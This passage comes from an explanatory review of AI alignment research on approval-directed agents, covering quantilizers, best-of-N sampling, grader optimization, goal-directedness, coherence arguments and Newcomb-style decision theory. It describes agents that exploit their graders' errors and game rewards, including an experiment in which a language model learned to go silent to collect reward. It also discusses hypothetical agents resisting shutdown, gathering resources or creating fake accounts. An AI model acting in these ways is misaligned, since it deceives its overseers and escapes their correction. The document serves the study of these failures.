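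Christiano was not persuaded. He thought this prediction would be objectively bad, and comically bad to a person, so the dispute was about how hard it is for the machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He was unsure whether the mistake looks so obvious only because we are humans predicting humans.

An example with invented numbers shows why the predictor's uncertainty matters. Suppose the predictor is uncertain between two accounts of the ratings it has seen. The best ordinary action gets 0.8 under both, while some drastic action gets 1 under the expected-utility account and 0 under the other. If the predictor gives the expected-utility account a probability of $p$, the drastic action has an expected rating of $p$, and the agent takes it only if $p$ is above 0.8. So Yudkowsky's scenario requires a predictor that is confident in the wrong account. In this example,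 the agent is still safe if the predictor has merely failed to rule out the bad generalization.

But the example contains only one drastic action. Ryan Carey, another researcher, replied that Christiano's argument seems true of actions drawn from the range of things people do, where an action close to a good one is probably good too. It doesn't carry over to an agent that optimizes. A predictor can be excellent and still wildly overrate one action in a million. Even if their models of the user are identical, an agent that does the sort of thing people do will almost never come across that action, while an agent that compares all million and takes the highest-rated one will always choose it.

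### Quantilizers

Carey mentioned quantilizing as an example of the safer kind of choice. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, had introduced the idea in a 2015 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, for example everything a person might do in the situation, weighted by likelihood. It sorts these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random. An approval-directed version would sort by predicted approval instead.

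Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution and $Q_q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions below the cut-off have probability 0. Actions above it keep their relative weights, but those weights add up to only about $q$, so each has to grow by a factor of $1/q$ to make the total 1. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever is left over, which is at most the same multiple. Therefore

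$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

If every action has some hidden cost $c(a) \ge 0$, multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most 100 times. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly or why. Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same limit on cost scores higher on the measure the agent is maximizing.

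If the overseer would wrongly rate a disastrous action above everything else, and that action has probability 0.001 among ordinary actions, a full maximizer takes it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes it with probability $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$. The table also includes a cruder procedure, which draws $N$ actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest rating. It picks the disastrous action whenever that action is among the draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$.

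| Quantilizer: fraction kept | Chance of disaster | Best of $N$: actions drawn | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| top 10% | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| top 1% | 10% | 100 | 9.5% |
| top 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 63% |

A designer can now set the strength of the search as a number. At the top 0.1%, the quantilizer no longer gives any protection, because the disaster takes up the whole fraction it keeps.

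Developers use the best-of-$N$ procedure with language models. The language model writes several answers, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, scores them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind such methods, warns that a larger $N$ may make it easier to find answers that exploit the scoring model's errors. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or reverses exactly once. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

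Suppose ordinary actions have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratings track those values perfectly, and the invented disaster is worth −10. The average result rises from 0.49 with one draw to 0.80 with ten, then drops to −0.06 with a hundred and about −6 with a thousand. A designer who tested up to ten draws would see only improvement.

Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-$N$ more favorably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure how often the chosen answer beats a fresh one in a side-by-side comparison, and prove that best-of-$N$ is optimal by that measure if $N$ is well tuned. Performance still deteriorates when $N$ is too large, so they add a penalty for answers that the original model was unlikely to write, and prove that performance then doesn't decay as $N$ grows. Because their measure counts a catastrophic answer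 as one lost comparison, the same as a clumsily worded one, it suits chatbots better than the disaster above.

### When the limit fails

According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that small risks accumulate. If a quantilizer runs a 1% risk of disaster per decision, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred independent decisions is 63%, compared with 9.5% for someone acting from the base distribution, whose risk per decision is about 0.1%.

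The risk is greater if a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it takes three, each with a probability of 0.1 among ordinary actions, so that a person would complete the series one time in a thousand. If the overseer wrongly gives each step the top rating, an agent that quantilizes step by step at $q = 0.1$ can take all three with certainty. Quantilizing over the whole series would have kept the risk at 1%. This is a problem for approval direction, where small actions were supposed to be a protection because, for example, a single character can't brainwash anyone. A quantilizer's bound is most useful when the agent makes one choice among whole plans, but the overseer then has to rate whole plans.

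The bound also assumes that the base distribution is fairly safe. *when to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to mention some failures when writing down a reward, but should not leave out mistakes she often makes herself. Human behaviour then fills in part of what the stated goal omits. MIRI's example is a system that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. Few human plans look like that, so a quantilizer would seldom choose one. For the same reason, it would seldom hand its decisions to a maximizer, which an agent that accepts any good-enough result might do.

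In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the idea in three simulated tasks, giving each learner human demonstrations and a flawed measure of success. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the measure rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the measure rewarded it for leaning. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

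The agents that maximized the flawed measure scored highly on it in all three tasks but performed poorly at what Carey wanted. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every task, but their results against plain imitation of the demonstrations were mixed. In the hopping task, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% clearly beat the imitator, while in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, because that was the only task in which the flawed measure could never underrate a performance, but quantilizing didn't work best there. The experiments therefore support Carey's worry about maximizing more strongly than they support quantilizing as the remedy.

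A deeper difficulty with using human behaviour as a base is that an agent can have only a model of it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study agents that maximize a reward under a penalty for straying from such a model, a method closely related to quantilizing. A careful model of people can't rule out much in a new situation, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. It therefore gives some probability to things no person would ever do, and the agent can make those things more likely. If the true human probability of a disaster is zero but the model assigns it a probability of 0.005, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% may choose it 5% of the time.

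Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal predictor. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the predictor, no matter how safely the people the predictor learned from behaved. More data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep happening.

They also trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The penalty gave the agent a fixed budget for departing from the original model. With the larger of two budgets, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned half a point. The smaller budget was enough for the agent to always do something the original model would do about once in 22,000 tries, and the agent used most of it to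 move towards the same silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the large-budget agent's 89% of the time.

They propose using a more pessimistic model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible account of the human assigns to it, and it asks a person for help when the accounts differ too much to leave it a choice. An agent that stayed close to this model would be guaranteed to stay at least as close to the human. They don't yet have a practical way to compute the model. Ordinary quantilizers face a similar gap. In a 2026 discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant said that how to train one was still an open problem.

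### Agents that look for the grader's mistakes

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that the underlying mistake is building an agent that aims at good evaluations, and that limiting its search does not correct this. In his example, designers who want diamonds build an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. If the actor aims to find the highest-scoring plan, it pursues diamonds only when doing so happens to produce a high score. As it gets better at this, it searches more thoroughly for plans that fool the grader.

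He illustrates this with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She could make him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard, or about working hard itself. In the first case, he has a reason to find out what fools her. In the second, he can still make mistakes. One of Turner's correspondents imagined him reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. He would be overrating a terrible plan by mistake, without having looked for plans he would overrate.

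Turner's argument applies even when the agent can't tamper with its evaluator. An actor could score plans by the rating Albert Einstein would give them after thinking for a while, and it could search for plans that would have deceived him even though he is dead. Turner's complaint is therefore different from the danger that Arthur will corrupt Hugh. He also doesn't object to using grades in training. Rewarding an agent for touching a diamond changes how it thinks, but doesn't necessarily make it care about the reward.

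Turner names approval-directed agents among the designs his argument rules out, with the qualification "over a rich action space". He grants that they search over actions rather than plans, and that there are exponentially fewer actions. If the agent can choose from only a small set of actions, he expects the problem to be "pretty tame", though the design may have other faults. But if an action can be a three-paragraph description in English, he thinks seriously deceptive ones exist and a smart agent will find them. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor.

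Shah asked what the alternative was, since somebody has to instil the values in the boy who cares about hard work, and that can go wrong too. The mother might get a son who values challenging work, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Trainers who mean to reward an agent for diamonds may accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, and it will then pursue pictures with all its ability. Shah also thought Turner was asking too much of the grader, which only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its flaws. The grader could see the reasoning that led to a plan as well as the plan itself.

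Turner replied that values can be imperfect without being disastrous, because an agent doesn't search for the errors in its own values. Shah then pointed to Turner's own sketch of a diamond-seeking agent, which generates changes to a plan, predicts the results and keeps the changes that its internal diamond evaluation scores higher. He asked why that wasn't grader optimization. Turner said he was still somewhat confused about exactly where the line was. His best answer was that the two kinds of agent would come up with different plans in the first place. An agent trained with rewards for high scores would tend to study how the scoring works, while one trained with rewards for diamonds would tend to think about mines and factories. Shah accepted this but said it made safety depend on the training history, which Turner had left out of his argument.

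The best-of-$N$ procedure has no motive and no model of the overseer. It draws ordinary actions blindly and keeps the top-rated one, yet with a thousand draws it picks the disaster in the table 63% of the time. This supports Shah in this exchange, because it shows that a wide enough search finds the overseer's errors even when nothing is looking for them. But an agent that understands its overseer could go straight to those errors without a thousand draws, so that part of Turner's warning still holds.

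Turner's remedy is for agents to leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored. He says an agent that thinks about its own thinking would not choose to spend its next moment imagining something designed to manipulate it. A well-chosen $V_i$ for each step would have much the same effect, but Christiano wasn't sure how to analyse a system made of approval-directed parts, or whether existing training methods could produce one.

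## 2018 to 2022: Whether choosing by approval counts as having a goal

Turner assumes that an agent seeking high ratings has high ratings as its goal. Since the agent's rule has the same form as a rule for raising sales, approval-directed and goal-directed agents might differ only in name. Shah had already examined this question in a series of essays in late 2018 and early 2019, partly influenced by Christiano's proposal.

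### What a goal predicts

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah begins with a simple test that he finds both too broad and too narrow. Under this test, an agent is goal-directed if it searches over actions and takes the one that scores best on some measure of goodness. An agent that always takes an action whose name begins with the letter A would pass without pursuing anything in particular. The test also leaves out many people, who pursue goals without having a scoring rule in their brains.

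He preferred to ask whether knowing an agent's goal lets us predict what it will do in new situations. People expect a robot that fetches coffee to resist shutdown for the same reason Omohundro's chess player would, even though they have never seen the robot resist.

Suppose the shop's owner decides to retire and close it, a situation new to both her assistants. Someone who knows that the first assistant ranks outcomes by sales and the second goes by her ratings can predict that the first will try to keep the shop open and the second will help her close it. So "get a high rating" passes Shah's test about as well as "raise sales" does.

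Shah wanted the test to include goals such as human well-being and exclude "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with A", but he said he didn't know how to separate them in theory. Approval is an awkward case because it attaches to the agent's own action, as a first letter does, but predicting it requires knowing a good deal about the owner and her business.

He also suspected that people sometimes explain things in terms of goals because they lack a better explanation. Before anyone understood natural selection, people attributed the complexity of living things to a designer's intentions. The mathematics of selection now gives more detailed predictions, for example about how long evolutionary changes take. If observers call a machine goal-directed only because they lack a better model, they shouldn't trust that model in extreme situations, such as when the machine has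 a chance to seize power.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Some people thought mathematics had already settled whether advanced machines would have goals. Suppose a customer prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one she prefers. Starting with an apple, she pays a penny for a cherry, another for a banana, and a third to get an apple back.

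Coherence arguments use such losses to support the four conditions in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. One condition rules out circular preferences like the customer's. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four chooses as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A superintelligent machine would presumably avoid losses like the customer's, so people inferred that it would maximize expected utility, and then that it would gather resources and resist shutdown.

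Shah rejects the last inference, because the theorem doesn't limit what the outcomes can be. They can include the whole history $h$ up to the present and the action $a$ that follows. Take a robot that only twitches, and write $\pi(h)$ for what it does after history $h$. Then define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A robot that twitches at every one of 100 steps earns 100 points, and a robot that ever does anything else earns fewer, so constant twitching maximizes utility. The same construction works for any behaviour.

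To write this function down, we must already know what the robot does in every situation, so we can't use it to predict anything new. If the robot had hopped, an equally good function would have awarded points for hopping. So knowing only that a machine maximizes some utility function gives us no reason to expect it to gather resources.

Shah allowed that such a robot could even be intelligent, storing accurate forecasts that never affect its movements. He agreed that nobody would build one, but the reason is what people want from machines, which isn't part of the theorem. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he expected superintelligent systems to have goals by default, for economic reasons, and argued that researchers should look for equally useful designs without goals. He later became more inclined to expect goals, because he had come to think that deep reinforcement learning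 might lead to advanced AI after all.

A later critic objected that training a machine on later outcomes will weed out running in circles, even if some contrived utility function would count it as optimal. That is true and consistent with Shah's argument, which requires a separate reason to think that outcomes matter to the machine. Training on outcomes is a good one. A separate dispute began in 2020 over whether training on approval has the same effect.

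### Present actions and future states

A twitching robot can have a dangerous goal even if its utility function mentions only its own twitches. Suppose its battery has enough charge for one more step. It can twitch now and then stop for good, or it can spend this step plugging itself in and twitch at every step afterwards. If each twitch is worth 1 and the robot discounts later steps by a factor of $\gamma$, the options are worth

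$$\text{twitch now: } 1 \qquad \text{plug in: } \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, plugging in is worth 9, so the robot secures its power supply. With $\gamma = 1/3$, plugging in is worth only 0.5, so the robot twitches and lets the battery die. One of Shah's readers proposed a utility function with $\gamma = 1/3$, in which each twitch counts a third as much as the one before, to describe a robot that twitches whatever the consequences for its future. Another reader worried that a robot might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah replied that a robot aiming for as many twitches as possible would be a threat, but that motors wired to a random number generator have no such aim.

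The same arithmetic applies if we replace twitches with approval ratings. An agent that maximizes the sum of its future ratings has a reason to stay switched on, to keep its access to the owner and to make her easier to please. Christiano's agent maximizes only the rating of its present action, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, so it has no such reason of its own. Both agents have utility functions about approval, and in ordinary language both "want approval", but only the first gains from controlling what happens next.

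In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes separates preferences over future states from all other preferences, including those about what happens along the way. A reader objected that preferences over whole histories are still preferences about the physical world and might lead to even more power-seeking. The example of the robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ supports this objection, since the robot's history includes all its future twitches. Leaving future states out of the utility function is therefore not enough if future actions remain in it.

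An agent that cares about final outcomes will often seek resources such as money and computing power, and try to stay switched on, because these keep more outcomes within reach. Suppose one door leads to a single final outcome, and another leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three. If the four outcomes have random values, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four, so the agent usually chooses that door. If the room gives access to 99 outcomes, the agent chooses it 99% of the time. If the random values instead belong to the act of opening each door, the agent picks the second door half the time, however many outcomes are behind it.

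Turner proved a general result of this kind for far-sighted agents whose rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution. He acknowledged that developers don't choose rewards that way, though he thought this didn't matter much. Overseers' ratings aren't random either. An owner who wants her shop to prosper likes to keep her options open, so she will often rate the second door higher, and her assistant will then gather resources for her.

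Shah described something similar when discussing agents that imitate people. Such an agent would acquire resources where it had seen the person do so. It would take an unfamiliar resource only if it was confident that the person would, and otherwise it might look for more evidence. It would have the person's instrumental subgoals and no extra ones. For an approval-directed agent, this is less reassuring than having no instrumental subgoals at all, and how reassuring it is depends on how much the overseer wants money and influence.

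### The pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) accepted that any behaviour maximizes some utility function but denied that this makes coherence irrelevant. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making the rest impossible. Inventing a utility function for a creature also does not show that the creature has those preferences.

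Her main example is a program called Assistant-Bot. It agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for nothing more than she could have had for $5. If Assistant-Bot really cares about the gym and the money, but weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Somebody could also interpret it as liking this exact sequence of purchases, in which case its choices wouldn't show that it was making a mistake.

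Grace describes three routes by which such pressure can act:

- The agent may notice the conflict and reform itself.
- Its makers, or the process that selects it, may favour more coherent versions.
- Coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

She expects the reformed agent to resemble the original, with less waste. If a creature will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on a rate of about twelve than come to prefer one particular sequence of trades. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them. So an agent that starts with something like goals will tend to pursue them more forcefully as it becomes coherent, and will rarely end up as a twitching robot.

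She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and the arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with no preferences.

Shah replied that Grace's essay had misunderstood his argument. He was disputing the step from "intelligent" to "cares about things", and questioned whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's latest language model, could be said to care about anything. He did not dispute that an agent which already cares about things will do better by pursuing them consistently. Grace suggested distinguishing systems that weakly have goals, because outcomes sometimes affect their decisions, from systems that strongly have them. They agreed that coherence pushes systems from weakly having goals toward strongly having them, and that the size of this effect is unknown. Grace wrote up the result in AI Impacts' *What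 do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and Shah approved the summary.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted that the weak-to-strong claim had a definite meaning. He compared expected utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but this wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. In his view, nobody could yet say what it means for a real agent, with its messy mix of concepts and instincts, to be a coherent maximizer. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a system of health points that worked for doctors would be a great advance even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first.

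The pressure seems to act on an approval-directed agent indirectly, through the people who use and train it. Suppose the shop owner would give her highest rating to each of Assistant-Bot's three steps as it came up. Her assistant takes all three, and she pays $6. The assistant has no preference about the sequence as a whole, so it has no reason of its own to change, but the shop owner and the company that sold it to her do. If she learns to rate purchases more carefully, the optimization still happens in her judgement. If the company retrains the assistant on how much money its customers save each month, training selects for an outcome, and Grace's argument starts to apply to the assistant itself.

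### A goal that belongs to somebody else

Some of Shah's readers thought he had excluded approval from the category of goals by definition. One commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* would have been "very surprised" if any eventual definition of goal-directedness left out approval-directed agents, since doing what another agent likes is a goal in the ordinary sense. The commenter was willing to exclude the agent that prefers the letter A, because renaming the actions would change its choices. Approval doesn't depend on names, so excluding it seemed ad hoc.

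Shah came to agree with much of this. He said he would no longer call an agent that pursues other agents' goals "not goal-directed", but he still saw a meaningful distinction between such an agent and one with its own goal. In his example, his assistant pursues goal X because he does, and when he switches to goal Y, so does the assistant. An agent whose own goal was X would have resisted the switch, since it would get less X. Shah thought "goal-directed" might be the wrong term for what he cared about, which was whether an agent has the usual instrumental subgoals.

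One reader of *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* compared an agent that studies a person to help her achieve her goals with one that studies a racing car to make it go faster. The two didn't seem fundamentally different to the reader, since both learn how something works and then act on it. But a person can object, and an agent unsure what she wants can learn from her objection. For example, if she reaches for the off switch, she probably wants the agent off. Shah basically agreed with the comparison.

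His example assumes that the assistant notices when he changes his mind. Another reader asked whether "the assistant" meant a finished network or a network together with continuing training, and Shah said he meant the second. If developers stop training a network that has learned to imitate someone pursuing X, the network may go on pursuing X after the person has moved on to Y. The same problem arises for a model of the shop owner's ratings. If she gave all her ratings while she was trying to expand, and the model learned only that she likes growth, the assistant may oppose her retirement. For some purposes it then has a goal of its own, although nobody gave it one and its rule is still based only on approval.

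Readers also disagreed about how much an imitator must take on from the person it copies. One argued that to predict what someone with a goal would do in a new situation, the imitator has to do the same sort of reasoning she does. Another pointed out that greater ability would still make the person better at achieving her own aims, but would only make the imitator better at copying her as she was. An approval-directed agent falls between the two, because greater ability also lets it find actions that she would rate highly but would never have thought of.

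### Planning without an outermost goal

Most of this debate concerned agents with a single fixed goal. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked, in *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, why people took such a goal for granted. In the usual picture, as nostalgebraist described it, a machine has many abilities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, each aimed at its own result. A "wrapper", an outermost process with one unchanging goal, decides which ability to use.

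People don't seem to have a wrapper, a fixed goal that governs all their reasoning. They can plan both a chess move and a trip to buy milk, but they also change their goals over the years and often welcome the change. So the ability to reason about means and ends, even across very different domains, doesn't require a wrapper. nostalgebraist thought that agents with a wrapper were inevitably hard to align, but that an agent without one might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion.

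In an answer to *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, Rob Bensinger argued that goals can start out unstable and become stable, because stable goals give an agent more influence over the future. He imagined Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon and then wants different things. The human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two could also agree on a compromise and stick to it, which would waste less effort than repeatedly undoing each other's work. Another answer was that a mind whose goals keep shifting will still pursue most instrumental subgoals.

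An approval-directed agent is closer to having a wrapper than a person is, because its outermost rule never changes, though what the rule favours changes with the overseer's judgement. The pressure Bensinger describes would act on the agent if, on Monday, it cared which ratings would guide it on Tuesday. It doesn't care about this unless the overseer would approve of it protecting her present opinions from later change, as someone trying to give up smoking might. The other answer also depends on goals that concern the future, since even a changing series of such goals can make money and power useful at every stage. Whether the goal is fixed therefore matters less here than whether it extends beyond the present action.

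### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

A measure of goal-directedness could in principle settle some of this by experiment. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and two colleagues tried to distinguish real agents from systems whose behavior merely fits a contrived utility function. Any such measure must limit which utility functions count, because otherwise the twitching robot would get the highest score.

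*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities when given a goal. Many other tests of language models mix up what a model can do with what it tries to do. Suppose a model can compare prices correctly whenever asked, but when told to find the cheapest of ten suppliers, it checks two and stops. It has failed through lack of persistence. Psychologists also look for persistence when they study goal-directedness in people, along with attention to consequences and resistance to distraction.

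This measure alone would not distinguish the two shop assistants. Told to raise sales, the sales-ranking assistant uses every ability it has, including the ability to create fake accounts. The approval-directed assistant doesn't use that ability, so it scores lower, but a lazy model could get the same low score. If the tester instead sets the goal as "do what the owner would rate highly", the approval-directed assistant should score close to the maximum. The result therefore depends on which goal the tester sets. The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) expresses this difficulty more generally.

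To tell the assistants apart, a tester would need situations in which ratings and sales conflict, as with the garish advertisement. These situations would still not distinguish an assistant that wants a high rating for its present action from one that wants high ratings in total. For that, the tester would have to offer an action that the owner would rate poorly today but that would bring the assistant better ratings every day afterwards, similar to the robot's choice at the power socket.

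## 2019: Whether the overseer's or the agent's reasoning decides the action

If an overseer and an agent reason about outcomes differently, cases where their reasoning favours different actions will show whose reasoning controls the agent's behaviour. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld analysed such cases mathematically in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019). He assumes that the overseer rates each action by the expected value of a utility function, much as Christiano told Hugh to rate actions by their consequences. The overseer therefore calculates an expected value for outcomes while the agent calculates one for ratings, and they may disagree about how to calculate expected values.

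### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of this disagreement is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player has a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before she chooses, a predictor examines her and puts the million in the opaque box only if it expects her to take that box alone. She knows its predictions are right 90% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

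An evidential decision theorist treats each action as evidence about the world and picks the one that would be the best news. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes this as choosing the action $a$ with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$, the average utility in cases where people take that action. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the usual sums:

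$$\text{one box: } 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$$

On this reasoning she should take one box, and the same holds for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A causal decision theorist counts only what an action would bring about. In notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, she maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(a)]$, where $do(a)$ means that somebody sets the action from outside, so that it carries no information about what came before. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the probability $p$ that the opaque box is full is the same whatever she does:

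$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

She takes both boxes, whatever $p$ is. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains why she ignores the evidence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't cause the next toss to land heads.

The usual objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Neal, who says the debate has gone on for 57 years without a consensus, thinks the player should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns, but only one if it simulates her thoughts. In that case she might be the simulation, whose choice affects what goes into the box. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of the philosophers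 who answered favoured one box and 39% favoured two.

Someone who designs a machine may want it to follow a different theory from the one they would want if they were standing in front of the boxes themselves. Sjölander considers a policymaker who can choose which theory a whole population follows before the predictor examines anyone. With these sums of money, a population that follows causal decision theory does better only if following it makes the predictor less than 0.1 percentage points more likely to expect two-boxing. If the predictor can detect the theory at all well, a population that follows evidential decision theory ends up richer.

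Oesterheld expects software to face such problems more often than people do, because developers run many copies of the same program. Suppose a rival shop uses the same assistant as our shop owner, and the two copies choose the same pricing policy 90% of the time. Each shop earns 100 if both keep their prices up and 60 if both cut them. If only one cuts, it earns 120 and the other earns 30. An evidential reasoner expects 93 from keeping prices up and 66 from cutting, so she keeps them up. A causal reasoner cuts, since cutting earns more whatever the rival does.

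### What the overseer sees before rating

In Oesterheld's model, the agent acts and the overseer then rates the action. She knows the action $a$ and everything else the agent knows, and she also makes some observation $o$ of the world. She may have further information $k$ about how to rate. Her rating is $\mathbb{E}[U \mid k, a, o]$ if she is an evidential decision theorist and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid k, do(a), o]$ if she is a causal one.

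Suppose the agent has taken both boxes and a causal overseer hasn't seen the money. She would estimate the winnings at about 101,000 dollars, as would anyone who trusts the predictor. But if she rates actions by such estimates, taking one box is rated 900,000 and the agent does so, which she considers a mistake. To get the agent to take both boxes, she has to give ratings that don't match her estimates. Oesterheld assumes she does this, since she presumably cares most about the agent choosing correctly.

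He then compares two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the overseer counts the money before she rates the action. Once she has counted it, knowing the action does not change her estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid k,a,o] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid k,do(a),o] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid k,o].$$

In the other version, somebody invests the winnings out of her sight in something she values. She can estimate them only from the action, and her observation adds nothing:

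$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid k,a,o] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid k,a], \qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid k,do(a),o] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid k,do(a)].$$

Oesterheld proves that only the agent's decision theory determines the choice if the overseer rates by the money, and only the overseer's does if she rates by the action alone. The table gives the expected ratings for a 90% accurate predictor, with the added assumption that $p = 0.5$.

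| What the overseer rates by | Overseer's theory | Agent's theory | Expected rating, one box | Expected rating, both boxes | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either | Evidential | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| The money | Either | Causal | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
| The action alone | Evidential | Either | 900,000 | 101,000 | One box |
| The action alone | Causal | Either | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |

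The proof for ratings based on the money uses the law of total expectation. If you average your future estimates over everything you might learn, you get the estimate you have now. An evidential agent that considers taking one box expects a rating of 1,000,000 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The average is 900,000, which is also its own estimate of the winnings. With capital letters for things the agent doesn't know yet, and $R$ for the rating,

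$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid K,a,O]\,\big|\,a\big] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid a].$$

If the overseer is causal, the inner expectation contains $do(a)$ instead of $a$, but its value doesn't change when she has counted the money, so the result is the same. If the agent is causal, $do(a)$ replaces $a$ in the outer expectation, and the same steps give $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(a)]$.

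When the overseer rates by the action alone, the contents of the opaque box have no effect on the rating. The rating depends only on the action and on $K$, and the action neither affects $K$ nor gives evidence about it. It therefore makes no difference whether the agent treats its action as evidence or as a cause:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a)].$$

Both kinds of agent compare the same two numbers and choose the action with the larger one. Averaging over $K$ shows that these numbers are $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$ if the overseer is evidential and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(a)]$ if she is causal.

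Oesterheld treats these as extreme cases and notes that a real overseer may draw on both the action and the world. Suppose she counts the money with probability $s$, whatever the agent does, and otherwise sees only the action. If she is evidential and the agent is causal, the expected rating for one box exceeds the rating for both by

$$799{,}000\,(1-s) - 1{,}000\,s,$$

so the agent takes one box unless she counts the money more than 799 times in 800. If she is causal and the agent is evidential, it takes one box as long as she counts the money more than once in 800 times. With these stakes, whichever of them is evidential nearly always prevails, because the evidential argument for one box is worth 799,000 and the causal argument against it only 1,000.

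### Whose consequentialism it is

Oesterheld cites a comment in which Christiano treated it as crucial that the overseer looks only at the action, not its results. Christiano's agents therefore belong in the lower half of the table. Oesterheld's result supports the claim in *Abstract approval-direction* that designers needn't commit to a decision theory, provided the overseer rates actions before she learns anything new about the world. However, ratings given that early are less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. Oesterheld concludes that if the overseer looks at both the action and the world, designers have to get both her decision theory and the agent's right.

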